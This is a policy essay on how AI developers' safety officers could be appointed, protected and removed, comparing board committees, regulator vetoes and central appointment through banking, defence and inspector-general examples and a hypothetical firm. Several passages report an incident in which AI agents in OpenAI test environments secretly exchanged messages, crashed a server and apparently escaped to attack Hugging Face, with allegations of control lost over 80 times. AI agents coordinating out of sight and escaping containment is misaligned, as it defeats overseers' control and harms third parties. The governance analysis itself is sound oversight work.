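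The trust has power over directors, however, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee. The company's May 2025 policy had no rule on who appoints or removes that officer. Directors elected by the trust could adopt such a rule and would be well placed to enforce it. Until they do, the trust affects the officer only through the board's general authority over management.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could bring board committees to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It calls for each developer to have technical controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee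 is supposed to receive reports from everyone who runs or checks the controls and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

This closely resembles the three lines of defence, with an outside evaluator added. The internal team has a route to the directors, which many safety staff now lack. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, and neither Mascellino nor Business Standard reports any rule on who appoints or can dismiss the team's head. A company could set such a rule by giving its new committee the power that Facebook's privacy committee received in 2019. Meta, which signed the accord, has experience with such a committee for privacy and could use the same arrangement for model safety.

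### What the directors hear

A committee can act only on the information it receives, and in most companies people appointed by management decide what to pass on. OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face shows how much a committee may never hear about. According to Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's teams noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

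The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped and of failing to follow its own policies. It also alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the Foundation, whose committee was supposed to oversee such matters. No court has yet tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major developer had found.

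Giving the committee the power to appoint and remove the safety officer would help with part of this problem. An officer who owed the job to the directors, and met them regularly without management in the room, would have a reason and an opportunity to mention the strange messages in May. But the staff who advised against stopping the evaluation may have honestly misjudged the danger. An officer the committee appointed could make the same mistake, or might never hear of the incident if the engineers thought it too minor to report.

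The directors therefore also need people who look for safety problems on their behalf. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization.

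OpenAI could fix this without any new law. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask that board for its own analysts and for direct access to test results. But analysts borrowed from the company would still depend on management for their next job, so the nonprofit would do better to hire its own.

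The committee would also need help finding its own candidates for the post. If it can only approve or reject management's candidates, the chief executive may propose a series of qualified, agreeable people who are optimistic about risk, and busy directors will probably accept one eventually. A committee that runs its own search can avoid this, although it will have few qualified candidates to choose from.

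### Replacing the directors

The other main weakness of a board committee is that directors can lose their own posts. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Caputo, who wants stronger boards, concedes that the episode shows institutions may not be enough.

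A board can protect a safety officer much more easily than it can dismiss a popular chief executive. The directors only have to refuse their consent to the removal, and few engineers would resign because a colleague had kept a job. The events of November 2023 are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary dispute over a safety officer. They are more relevant when the chief executive is willing to risk her own job, and directors who remember them may give in before a dispute gets that far.

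The 2025 agreements offer OpenAI's committee some protection. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But the memorandum has no similar rule for changes to the committee's membership. The nonprofit's board could appoint a more compliant committee with the same powers, and nearly all of that board's members, including Altman, are also directors of the company. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover new members, but a right to notice does not by itself include the power to block them.

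The Facebook order was stricter on this point. An independent nominating committee had to choose the members of the privacy committee, and removing them required a supermajority vote. An AI developer could adopt both rules for its board safety committee. A chief executive would then need more allies and more time to remove an inconvenient committee, and outsiders would be more likely to notice, though a determined board or controlling shareholder could still do it eventually.

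### Norhaven with a committee

Suppose three independent directors approved Norhaven's safety officer, and only they can dismiss the officer. They can also halt a release, and they must ignore the owners' profits when making decisions about safety. A week before launch, the officer sends the failed test results to them and the chief executive on the same afternoon. The directors learn that 6% of the attacks succeeded, when the company had promised to allow no more than 1%.

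The chief executive tells the directors a month's delay will cost $300 million. They have to set that loss aside because it falls on the owners. The expected damage to hospitals is $1 billion, but her point about the competitor still matters. If criminals could do 80% of that damage with the competitor's model anyway, holding back Norhaven's prevents only $200 million. The directors should then delay unless they think a month's use of the model is worth more than $200 million to its users. They doubt it is, so they halt the release.

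Suppose that the directors can halt a release but the chief executive appoints the officer, much as at OpenAI. The officer's term ends in the spring. The report to the committee states that the safeguards blocked 94% of attacks by highly skilled testers and that engineers are working on an improvement. Every statement in it is true, but it leaves out the 99% requirement. The directors approve the release after a short discussion.

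Even in the better version, the officer may face more trouble after the delay. The chief executive cannot dismiss the officer, but she can stop inviting the officer to planning meetings and give the testers fewer computers. The committee can stop this if it also controls the officer's budget. In the spring, the full board, which includes the chief executive, replaces two of the committee's three members. A month later, she asks the new committee to approve replacing the safety officer, and it agrees.

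## The case for a regulator's veto over each appointment

Norhaven's chief executive removed her safety officer by first changing the committee that protected the post. She could not have replaced a public regulator in the same way. Under regulatory pre-approval, a company still finds, employs and pays its safety officer, but the candidate cannot start work until the regulator consents. The company must also tell the regulator when the officer leaves. A stricter version also requires the regulator's consent to a dismissal.

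A company that wants a compliant safety officer may nominate someone who has never tested a model, or an executive with another full-time job who will approve whatever they are given. A regulator that interviews candidates can reject both, and a company that expects the interview may never propose them. Dismissals also become harder to hide, because the regulator learns of cases that might otherwise have ended in a confidential settlement and can ask what the officer had objected to. The company still directs the officer's daily work, so the government does not have to run anyone's safety team.

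British banks and foreign-owned American defence contractors already work under rules of this kind.

### A bank's chief risk officer

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after a financial crisis in which it proved hard to hold individual bankers responsible for their banks' failures. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The closest banking equivalent of a safety officer is the chief risk officer, who judges whether the bank is taking too much risk.

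The bank picks a candidate, collects references from past employers, checks for a criminal record and decides whether the person is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies to the PRA, which makes its own assessment and needs the FCA's agreement. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the candidate will answer for, so that after a failure nobody can claim it was someone else's job. The regulators can pause the deadline for a decision while they wait for information they have requested, according to the PRA's *Senior Managers Regime* guidance.

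Approval makes the officer personally liable. If the bank breaks a rule in the officer's area, the regulators can fine the officer, provided they can show that the officer did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The officer must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. The chief executive needs approval too and has the same duties, which gives her a personal reason not to suppress a warning.

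The regulators can veto the bank's choice of chief risk officer, but the bank can dismiss the officer without their consent. It only has to notify them, normally within seven business days, and sooner if the reasons cast doubt on the officer's fitness. The regulators can also force an officer out by withdrawing their approval or imposing a ban.

### Thousands of applications, hardly any refusals

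The Bank of England (2021) reports that the PRA received 6,323 applications between March 2016 and March 2021 and refused none, explaining that the PRA had "never been put in a position" where it had to refuse. In the 2025/26 financial year the PRA closed 1,250 cases, again without a refusal, and firms withdrew 31 of them, about one in 40. A year earlier they had withdrawn 60 out of 1,120. The FCA refused three applications in 2020, while firms or candidates withdrew 323.

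A critic could call this a rubber stamp. A defender would answer that firms withdraw weak candidates when the regulators' questions become awkward, and never nominate the weakest. The defence has some support, because a refusal requires formal notices, which HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) acknowledges can carry a stigma. A firm that expects a refusal therefore has good reason to withdraw first. But firms also withdraw because a candidate has taken another job or a reorganisation has fallen through, and nobody can count the people whom banks decided not to nominate. So although the figures show that the veto rarely blocks anyone openly, we cannot tell from them how many bad appointments it prevents.

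Regulators have also rarely punished people already in post. Sheen reported in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful action. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* still counted only one. In that case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. Other cases have followed. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB, another British bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration.

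The Staley case is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect safety officers, because a regulator punished a chief executive personally for going after someone who had raised a concern. He kept his job afterwards, though, which is less encouraging.

### Why Britain is loosening the rules

Banks have complained about the approval process for years. Their trade body, UK Finance (2023), called the length and delays "a huge challenge" and wanted fewer posts to need approval. Firms would only have to notify the regulators of appointments to the other posts.

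The government largely agreed, and in April 2026 HM Treasury announced that it would legislate to remove the need for prior consent to some senior manager appointments. The regulators could choose posts for which a firm assesses its own candidate and then notifies them. They could still insist on prior approval at a particular firm, and could act later if doubts arose about the person. The Treasury also plans to cut the deadline for decisions from three months to two. It wants to reduce administrative cost and delay, and shares with the regulators a target of halving the regime's burden on firms. The changes need an act of Parliament, and the regulators have yet to propose which posts would move to notification. Many respondents wanted to keep prior approval for the most senior or critical posts, which might well include the chief risk officer.

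A minority objected to the change. They feared that parent companies would press firms into unsuitable appointments, and that regulators would lose an objective check and know less about who was joining and leaving. Supporters of a veto over AI safety officers hope it would prevent the same problems, so Britain's reform is some evidence against their case. But the Treasury was dealing with thousands of approvals a year across the whole financial industry (the FCA alone granted 5,264 in 2024–25, according to an earlier HM Treasury consultation), while a rule for AI developers might cover five or ten posts.

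### Directors whom the Pentagon approves

An American company needs a security clearance to work on classified contracts. If a foreign investor controls the company, the government must first determine that the investor cannot access classified information or interfere with the work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, usually handles this through an agreement about who sits on the company's board.

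Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps some seats, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, works this way. A proxy agreement goes further by handing the owner's votes to proxy holders, who run the company independently and need the owner's approval only for a few large matters, such as a merger or the sale of most assets. Outside directors and proxy holders must be American citizens living in the United States, have no previous connection to the company or its owner, and qualify for a security clearance. The owner can propose candidates, but the agency must approve them.

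The agency's standard agreements also restrict removal. An owner who wants to remove an outside director must notify the agency, and the removal normally takes effect only after the agency has approved a successor. There is an exception for emergencies, such as preventing a breach of the law. Proxy holders have more protection, because the owner can remove them only for serious failings such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

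These people are directors, while a safety officer is an employee, but the agreements also cover the appointment of one important employee, the facility security officer, who runs the daily protection of classified information. The outside directors sit on a government security committee within the board, and its chair must consent to the choice of officer. The Pentagon approves the directors and leaves them to approve the officer. An AI regulator could similarly approve the members of a board safety committee, which would have prevented Norhaven's chief executive from packing hers.

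The Pentagon can enforce all this because it is also the customer. A contractor that breaks its agreement can lose its clearance and with it the chance to win classified work. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the Pentagon could not ensure its oversight of these contractors was sufficient. An AI developer that sells mainly to businesses and the public does not depend on the government in this way, so a law would have to provide the penalty.

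### Can a regulator judge the candidates?

One objection is that governments lack expertise in AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) found that an OpenAI plan for federal oversight relied on testing methods that do not yet exist. She adds that the government lacks access to the models and the developers' talent. OpenAI itself wants the government's testing body to build its expertise before taking on major new duties.

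A regulator can judge a person more easily than a model. An official can read a candidate's published tests, telephone former colleagues and ask what the candidate would do about a borderline result. The official needs no technical knowledge to notice that the proposed safety officer also runs product launches. The regulator would find it harder to tell an excellent candidate from a merely plausible one, and would probably need advice from outside experts. But it would have time to consider each candidate, since Khan puts the number of leading developers at roughly five. The PRA, by comparison, decides more than a thousand cases a year.

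Delay is a smaller problem than it was when UK Finance complained. The PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27* gives a median of 29 days for spring 2026, down from 60 days in 2024/25. OpenAI took about two months to fill its Head of Preparedness post, so another month would be inconvenient but tolerable.

A sudden vacancy is harder to handle, since a developer should not go without a safety officer while the regulator reviews a candidate. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the British rule, which lets a firm fill an unforeseen gap for 12 weeks without approval. Since April 2026 the firm has only had to apply for approval within those 12 weeks, so an unapproved person can now stay in post for several months.

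A company may also choose candidates to please the regulator. It could nominate former officials, or people who have held the same job elsewhere, and pass over a brilliant researcher with an awkward manner. One respondent warned the PRA that giving weight to past approvals could create a "closed shop". The PRA replied that there was no single right background. This danger may be greater in AI, which has few experienced candidates. A government might also reject someone for political reasons, and a later section considers how independent American federal bodies are. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help reduce these risks. British candidates can already appeal a refusal to a tribunal.

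### After the officer starts work

The most serious weakness of a veto over appointments is that it limits only management's power to choose the officer. Management keeps its other powers over the post and may use them to put pressure on even an excellent appointee.

Britain's main answer is personal liability, which gives the officer a reason to resist pressure and to keep a record of having done so. But it may discourage good people from taking the job. Firms told the Treasury that the British rules put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans, and most of the leading AI developers are American. Liability can also make an officer too cautious, because there is no fine for delaying a safe model.

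Conditional approval might work better. British regulators can already attach conditions when they approve someone, but they seldom do because the process involves formal notices. The Treasury intends to let firms apply for conditional approvals without those notices. An AI regulator could approve an officer on condition that the officer's bonus does not depend on launches, that the testers keep a fixed share of the company's computing, and that the officer can speak to the regulator without asking permission. This would give the regulator some influence over the officer's pay and budget without letting it direct the officer's work.

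### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal of 2026, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but would not give that official, or anyone else in government, a veto or any other say over whom a developer appoints. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the whole bill, mentions no such power. The bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

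The bill addresses the safety officer in one provision, which would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have to assess, among other things, the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework. An auditor could therefore report that a safety officer had a senior title but no authority. The developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and send a redacted report to the Under Secretary, but the Under Secretary could not order the developer to appoint someone else. Developers would also have to name three contacts for the government, but the bill does not require any of them to work on safety.

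The drafters were much stricter about outsiders. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which must prove that it is independent of the AI industry and that its staff are qualified. Congress would have officials vet these outside verifiers but not the person inside the company who judges its models. The verifier's findings would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the government would depend less on the officer for information.

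An officer who did want to warn the government would be poorly protected. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that any employee could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel, but that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, so an employee who reported one might lose their job.

Other proposals also focus on models. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan that Khan examined, federal testers would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. Khan reports that Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail government tests. A regulator with that power would have less need for a veto over appointments, but it would still want an honest officer to tell it about problems its tests missed.

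### Norhaven with a regulator

Suppose Norhaven works under rules like the British ones. It first proposes its head of sales strategy as safety officer. The regulator asks him how he would know whether a test of the model's safeguards was too easy, and he has no answer. Norhaven withdraws his name, and official statistics record one withdrawal and no refusal. Norhaven then proposes someone who has tested models for six years, and the regulator approves the appointment in a month.

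A week before the launch, the new officer finds that 6% of attacks succeed and tells both the chief executive and the regulator that afternoon. The chief executive can still release the model, because the regulator's veto covers appointments, not products. Waiting would still cost the company more than its own expected loss from a disaster. But she may well decide to wait, because a fine or a ban from the industry would fall on her personally, and she can no longer claim that she did not know about the risk.

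A more determined chief executive dismisses the officer for poor performance on Monday. The PRA lists a departure over performance as an example of an unforeseen vacancy, so under a similar rule she can appoint a deputy the same day without approval. She notifies the regulator of the dismissal but does not have to wait for a reply. The deputy accepts the engineers' promise of a fix, and Norhaven releases the model on Friday. Under the rule for American defence contractors, the dismissal would not have taken effect until the regulator had approved a successor, so the officer would still have been in post on Friday. The chief executive could, however, have overruled the finding and released the model.

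## The case for one central authority that appoints officers at every developer

Norhaven's chief executive could dismiss her safety officer because she was still the officer's employer. The regulator had approved the appointment but did not control the job. Under central appointment, the chief executive could not dismiss the officer. A single outside body would employ the safety officers, assign one to each developer, direct their work, and move or remove them when necessary. Norhaven's officer would still work at the company alongside its engineers.

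School nurses already work this way. One health service employs the nurses at several schools in a town, so if a head teacher dislikes one of them, the service can move her to another school without harming her career. A nurse who sees a tenth of her pupils fall ill in one week can ask the others whether that is unusual. They all follow the same rule on how long a child with a fever must stay at home.

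A central authority could bring similar benefits at AI developers. An officer whose next job depends on the authority has less reason to please the host company. The authority could apply one standard everywhere, while each developer now writes its own. It could also notice patterns across developers. OpenAI's staff saw AI agents exchanging strange messages in May 2026 and did not realise how serious this was. If officers at three developers had reported similar messages to the same office, someone there might have taken them more seriously.

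None of the main proposals for governing AI in 2026 would have one central authority appoint safety officers at every developer. The case for doing so is extrapolated from governments that have tried central appointment in their own departments and state-owned companies.

### New York moves its inspectors out of the agencies

An inspector general audits and investigates the government agency in which they work. By the mid-1980s, New York City had inspectors general throughout its government, and each answered to both the head of their agency and the commissioner of the Department of Investigation. The department is an anti-corruption body founded in 1873 after the politician William "Boss" Tweed and his associates looted the city.

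This dual reporting ended after city officials allegedly took bribes in exchange for contracts to collect unpaid parking fines, and the department failed to investigate properly. In 1986 an executive order made every inspector general report to the department's commissioner alone and moved most of their work into the department's offices. Jocelyn Strauber, a recent commissioner, described the change in *Chasing Facts, Not Headlines* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2025), a speech to other inspectors. She credits the change with making the inspectors more independent and helping them share information, which exposed weaknesses that affected several agencies at once.

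The reorganisation also increased the department's staff from 121 to 694. Some of the new staff probably transferred from the agencies, but the department clearly had far more resources than before. It is therefore hard to tell how much of its later success came from the new line of command.

The department has investigated powerful people. It made 370 arrests in 2024, according to Vital City's *An Underutilized Tool in the Fight for Good Government*. It also helped build the first criminal case in the city's history against a sitting mayor, Eric Adams, which the federal Justice Department later dropped. Strauber stood beside the prosecutors when they announced the charges. Adams had the power to dismiss her but did not, and she reports that nobody at City Hall pressed her to abandon an investigation. That is her own account, but the indictment is good evidence that the department could act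 against the mayor.

The department has not always been so independent. Vital City reports that under Mayor Rudy Giuliani, it lost its role in an inquiry into $43 million of city contracts. Federal authorities had complained that the commissioner, an old friend of Giuliani's, put the inquiry at risk by briefing him on it. The 1986 reform freed inspectors from their agency heads but left them under a commissioner whom the mayor chooses.

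The department has strong legal powers over its host agencies. It can read most city records without a subpoena, and city employees who learn of corruption must report it or face discipline. But some agencies withheld information during Strauber's tenure or dealt with corruption complaints themselves, though she considers this relatively rare. Her best remedy was to ask senior City Hall officials to tell the agency it had to cooperate, and then to hold training sessions that the agency's executives had to attend.

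When a New York agency head ignores an inspector, the inspector's commissioner can call the agency head's boss at City Hall, who can order cooperation. AI developers have no equivalent boss. If a central authority's officer could not get test results from Norhaven, the authority would have to go to Norhaven's board, a regulator or a court, and any of these would probably take longer than the week before a launch.

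Some influential figures in the Adams administration also treated Strauber's department as an outsider and kept it at a distance, which no legal power could fix. She thought this was proper for officials under investigation, but it also limited preventive work, such as jointly searching the city's data for signs of waste. "Mandated reporting is no substitute for open regular communication", she told the conference. This supports the defenders of company control, who expect engineers to speak more freely to a colleague than to an outsider.

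A central body may also try to expand its authority. Mark Peters, who ran the department under Mayor Bill de Blasio, claimed control over the special commissioner who investigates the city's schools, a post deliberately kept separate from the department, according to findings published by the City of New York (2018). De Blasio eventually dismissed Peters, but critics pointed out that the department had also published several reports that embarrassed the mayor.

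### Florida leaves them in the building

Florida made a similar change in 2014 but kept its inspectors general inside their agencies. Until then, the head of each state agency appointed and removed its inspector general. Many lawmakers thought this made the inspectors easy to influence (Hinman, *Raulerson bill changes who watches the watchers*, 2014). The reform gave a Chief Inspector General in the governor's office the power to appoint inspectors in the governor's agencies. It passed the state's lower chamber by 114 votes to none (Florida House of Representatives, *Final Bill Analysis*, 2014).

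The Florida Statutes' *Agency inspectors general* (2023) sets out how the state now divides the five powers. The chief runs a national search for each inspector and sets the salary. Inspectors' contracts may not include performance bonuses. Only the chief can remove an inspector, and only for cause. The chief must first give the governor 21 days' notice, during which the inspector can send the governor a written objection. The inspector reports to the chief and can hire and dismiss staff without the agency's permission.

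The law gives the agency head general supervision of the inspector "for administrative purposes". She can request an audit but cannot order one, and neither she nor the governor may stop one. She still has some influence because the inspector must submit the yearly audit plan for her approval.

Requiring cause for removal protects inspectors less than it appears to, because the law counts "concerns regarding performance" as a cause. A chief who wanted to remove an inspector over an unwelcome report could probably cite poor performance. The chief also has little protection. An early version of the reform, described in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2014), would have required the governor to consult the state's cabinet before choosing a chief, but the final bill mainly set a deadline for the choice.

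In the financial year 2024–25, 32 inspector general offices in Florida's state agencies received 32,899 complaints and completed 3,258 investigations not covered by the state's whistleblower law, according to the Florida Office of the Chief Inspector General's *Florida State Agency Offices of Inspectors General Metrics Report* (2025). About a quarter of those investigations found that an allegation was true, and managers took 292 personnel actions as a result. These figures are self-reported, and a large number of complaints could reflect either good inspectors or bad agencies.

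Some Florida agencies answer to the elected cabinet rather than to the governor alone, and their heads still appoint and remove their own inspectors. A better test would be whether centrally appointed inspectors uphold more complaints against senior people than these inspectors do. The published totals combine the two groups, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

Hosts can weaken an inspector by filling the office's time with unrelated work. Of the 649 people in the inspectors' offices, 104 do work unrelated to the inspector general law. One office, for example, has 42 people who hear appeals about welfare benefits, and another has 29 who run background checks. This work may be useful, and some of it may suit an independent office. But an AI developer could similarly occupy a safety officer's team with customers' security questionnaires.

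Florida also offers the best example of comparison across organisations. Since 2021 the chief has coordinated cybersecurity audits in many agencies at once. Her office writes the standard tests and trains the auditors, each inspector publishes separate findings, and the chief summarises the results every September. A central AI authority could similarly coordinate tests of whether models help with cyberattacks, so that an officer would know whether a 6% failure rate was normal or alarming.

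### India's officers on loan to companies

Most of New York's and Florida's inspectors watch government departments, which do not sell competing products. India's system also covers companies. Chief Vigilance Officers look for corruption and try to prevent it in ministries and in companies the central government owns. The government appoints these officers, sometimes in batches, but a national body, the Central Vigilance Commission, can block any candidate. Bureaucrats India's *ACC Appoints 7 Chief Vigilance Officers Across Key PSUs and Departments* reports that a cabinet committee approved seven at once, in industries from petroleum to steel.

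The Central Vigilance Commission's *Vigilance Manual 2026* (2026) states that a vigilance officer should ordinarily be an outsider on loan for three years. The government can extend the posting by two years, or the officer can move to another organisation for three more if the Commission agrees. Nobody may serve as vigilance officer in the same organisation twice.

The Indian Department of Personnel and Training's *Appointment of Chief Vigilance Officers (CVOs) in CPSEs and other organizations* (2022) makes it hard for a company to buy the officer's loyalty. Officers draw the pay of their civil service grade and get no share in performance bonuses. Applicants may choose a city but not a company. They cannot go to an organisation they come from, or to one that their office dealt with directly in the previous three years, and an outsider cannot take a permanent job with the host company afterwards.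 A ministry that wants to remove an officer early must first ask for the Commission's comments but does not need its consent.

India's state-owned banks are the closest parallel to competing AI developers. A general manager at one of these banks can apply to be vigilance officer at another, but not at their own. India therefore places managers from one bank inside a competitor, where they have access to sensitive files. This is fairly easy because the government controls both banks. OpenAI and Anthropic have no common owner, and a later section considers whether competition law would allow anything similar.

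The Commission's manual makes the Indian officer both an adviser who reports directly to the company's chief executive and an "extended arm of the Commission". According to the Department of Public Enterprises, a training course for vigilance officers recommended in November 1970 that they answer directly to the heads of their companies, and the Commission agreed that the officer should act as a special assistant to the head.

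A chief executive will tell an adviser things that she would hide from an inspector, and she may fix a problem more quickly when the person raising it works for her. But she also writes the first draft of the officer's annual appraisal, which a senior civil servant reviews before the head of the Commission makes the final assessment. An officer who investigates the chief executive's favourite supplier must therefore hope that the Commission will see through an unfair draft. The chief executive is also responsible for filling vacancies in the officer's unit, so she can leave it understaffed.

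The Commission has issued guidance on protecting vigilance staff from victimisation, which suggests that some hosts retaliate. The rules cannot show how often this happens, or whether officers chosen this way uncover more corruption than a company's own appointees would.

### Stronger and weaker forms of central control

China's system is much tighter. The Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection stations teams of inspectors inside ministries and other central bodies, and one team may cover several of them. The commission chooses each team's leader, directs its work and receives its reports. The Party strengthened its control of these teams during the 2010s, partly because inspectors who relied on their hosts for promotion and benefits had little reason to investigate the people they worked beside.

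That reasoning is the same as New York's, but China's results are a poor guide for AI developers. The commission punishes political disloyalty as well as corruption, and neither courts nor newspapers can freely check its findings. A large number of punishments could therefore reflect honest investigation, political purges or both.

In the US federal government, the president appoints the inspectors general of the larger agencies with the Senate's consent, while many smaller bodies choose their own. Vital City explains that the president's appointees report to Congress as well as to the executive branch, and that Congress must receive notice before one is removed. A coordinating council trains inspectors' staff, publishes professional standards and investigates complaints against inspectors. It cannot tell an inspector which cases to open or transfer an inspector to another agency.

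AI developers could copy the federal council of inspectors general fairly easily. Their safety officers could meet every month, compare methods and agree on a common test, without anyone changing employer. This would bring some of the benefits of comparison, but each officer would still depend on the company whose model they were judging, and their council could do little for an officer who lost the job. The federal council could not protect the 17 inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025.

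### How an AI version might divide the powers

A designer could borrow from both Florida and India. The table sets their rules beside one possible arrangement for AI developers.

| Power | Florida (governor's agencies) | India (state-owned companies) | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Chief Inspector General | Central government, from candidates the Commission has cleared | Central authority; the developer may object to a conflict of interest |
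| Remove | Chief Inspector General, for cause | Central government, after hearing from the Commission | Central authority, for cause |
| Pay and budget | Chief sets the salary; no performance bonus | Civil service pay; no performance bonus | Authority pays from a levy on developers; no bonus or shares |
| Instruct | Inspector chooses the scope of audits; agency head handles administration | Chief executive, with the Commission supervising | Authority sets test methods; developer sets security rules and working arrangements |
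| Receive reports | Chief Inspector General and agency head | Chief executive and the Commission | Authority, board and chief executive at the same time |

The developers would have to pay, since they create the risk, but they should not pay the officers directly. A compulsory levy, based on how much each company spends on developing AI, would stop a developer from withholding money after an unwelcome finding. If the authority placed 20 people at each of five developers, at $1 million per person a year, the total would be $100 million, an average of $20 million per developer. Norhaven expected to lose $300 million from a month's delay, so the salaries would be affordable. Computing for the tests would cost more, and the officer's team would need a guaranteed share of the developer's machines.

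Civil service pay, which India uses, would probably not attract people who can earn far more at the companies they would be judging. Many qualified candidates have also worked for a leading developer and still own shares in it. They would have to sell them before judging that company or any of its competitors, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

The authority should decide how officers test a model, such as how many expert attackers take part and for how long, but not what the officers find. Staff at headquarters may want a particular answer, for example because they fear criticism or are under pressure from a minister. A rule could require the authority to pass on each officer's finding unaltered and put any disagreement in writing beside it.

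A single standard also means that if headquarters approves a weak test, all its officers will use it, and five developers may miss the same danger. With today's separate standards, one company's testers may catch a problem that another's overlooked. The common tests should therefore be a minimum, and officers should be free to add their own.

### Terms and rotation

India's term of three years, with a possible two more, looks about right for AI. An officer needs several months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, which would take up much of a one-year posting. After five years, the officer may have become close to the people whose work they judge. The authority should stagger the terms so that most developers have an experienced officer in any year.

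Moving officers between developers would spread good methods and weaken their attachment to any one developer, but they would take secrets with them. An officer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI knows what Anthropic plans to release and how it trained its latest model. India's three-year rule on previous dealings would reduce this problem, but it would also exclude many of the best candidates, because there are only a handful of leading developers and people already move between them.

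A year at headquarters between postings might be a reasonable compromise. The officer could train newcomers and improve the common tests while the secrets went out of date, which happens quickly in AI. Officers who leave the corps could also have to wait a year before joining a developer. India's complete ban on permanent jobs with the host would protect their judgment better, but fewer people would apply to the corps.

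The officer's staff would also have to move to the authority, because testers employed by Norhaven would still depend on its managers. Florida solved this problem by letting inspectors hire and dismiss their own staff. Whether a private company must accept such a team in its offices depends on employment and company law, which a later section covers.

Even if the authority held all five powers, a developer's chief executive could still overrule the safety officer and release a model. Central appointment would work best if every developer required the officer's approval for a release, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. Without that rule, the authority would receive honest reports, but the models could already be on sale.

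### Who could run it

The industry's nearest thing to a central body is still being planned. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body with US government backing. The body could be a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about testing advanced models before release.

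The body discussed in those talks is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies hope to set it up by early 2027 and want it to be free of government control, ETV Bharat reports. It would turn their public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models. The companies have also considered letting it assess models itself. They have approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. These reports don't mention the authority having any say over whom a developer employs as its safety officer.

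Hassabis compared his proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA sets exams for people in the industry and can bar those who break its rules, but brokerage firms still choose their own compliance officers. A body that followed this model closely would license safety officers rather than appoint them, which would be easier to set up. It would keep out unqualified candidates and could bar from the industry any officer who signed a false report, but the company could still dismiss an honest officer.

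The planned authority could gain the power to appoint officers without an act of Congress if its members agreed by contract to accept the officers it sends and give them access to models. But a developer facing an expensive delay could leave, and Meta, which has rejected industry-wide coordination, might never join. The members would also be paying for and governing their own overseer.

Two federal bodies have no agreement with the companies to supply safety officers: the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, now called CAISSI, and the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump's administration announced in October 2026. Neither is reported to have any power to appoint, remove or direct a company's safety officer. CAISSI would be better suited to house a corps of officers because it already tests models, but it would need many more experts and much more money.

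At the signing of the White House Accord in September, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to the Hindustan Times, but did not explain how it would work. The accord itself points away from central appointment, since it leaves each company to set up its own checks. The signatories promise only to meet regularly to develop common standards.

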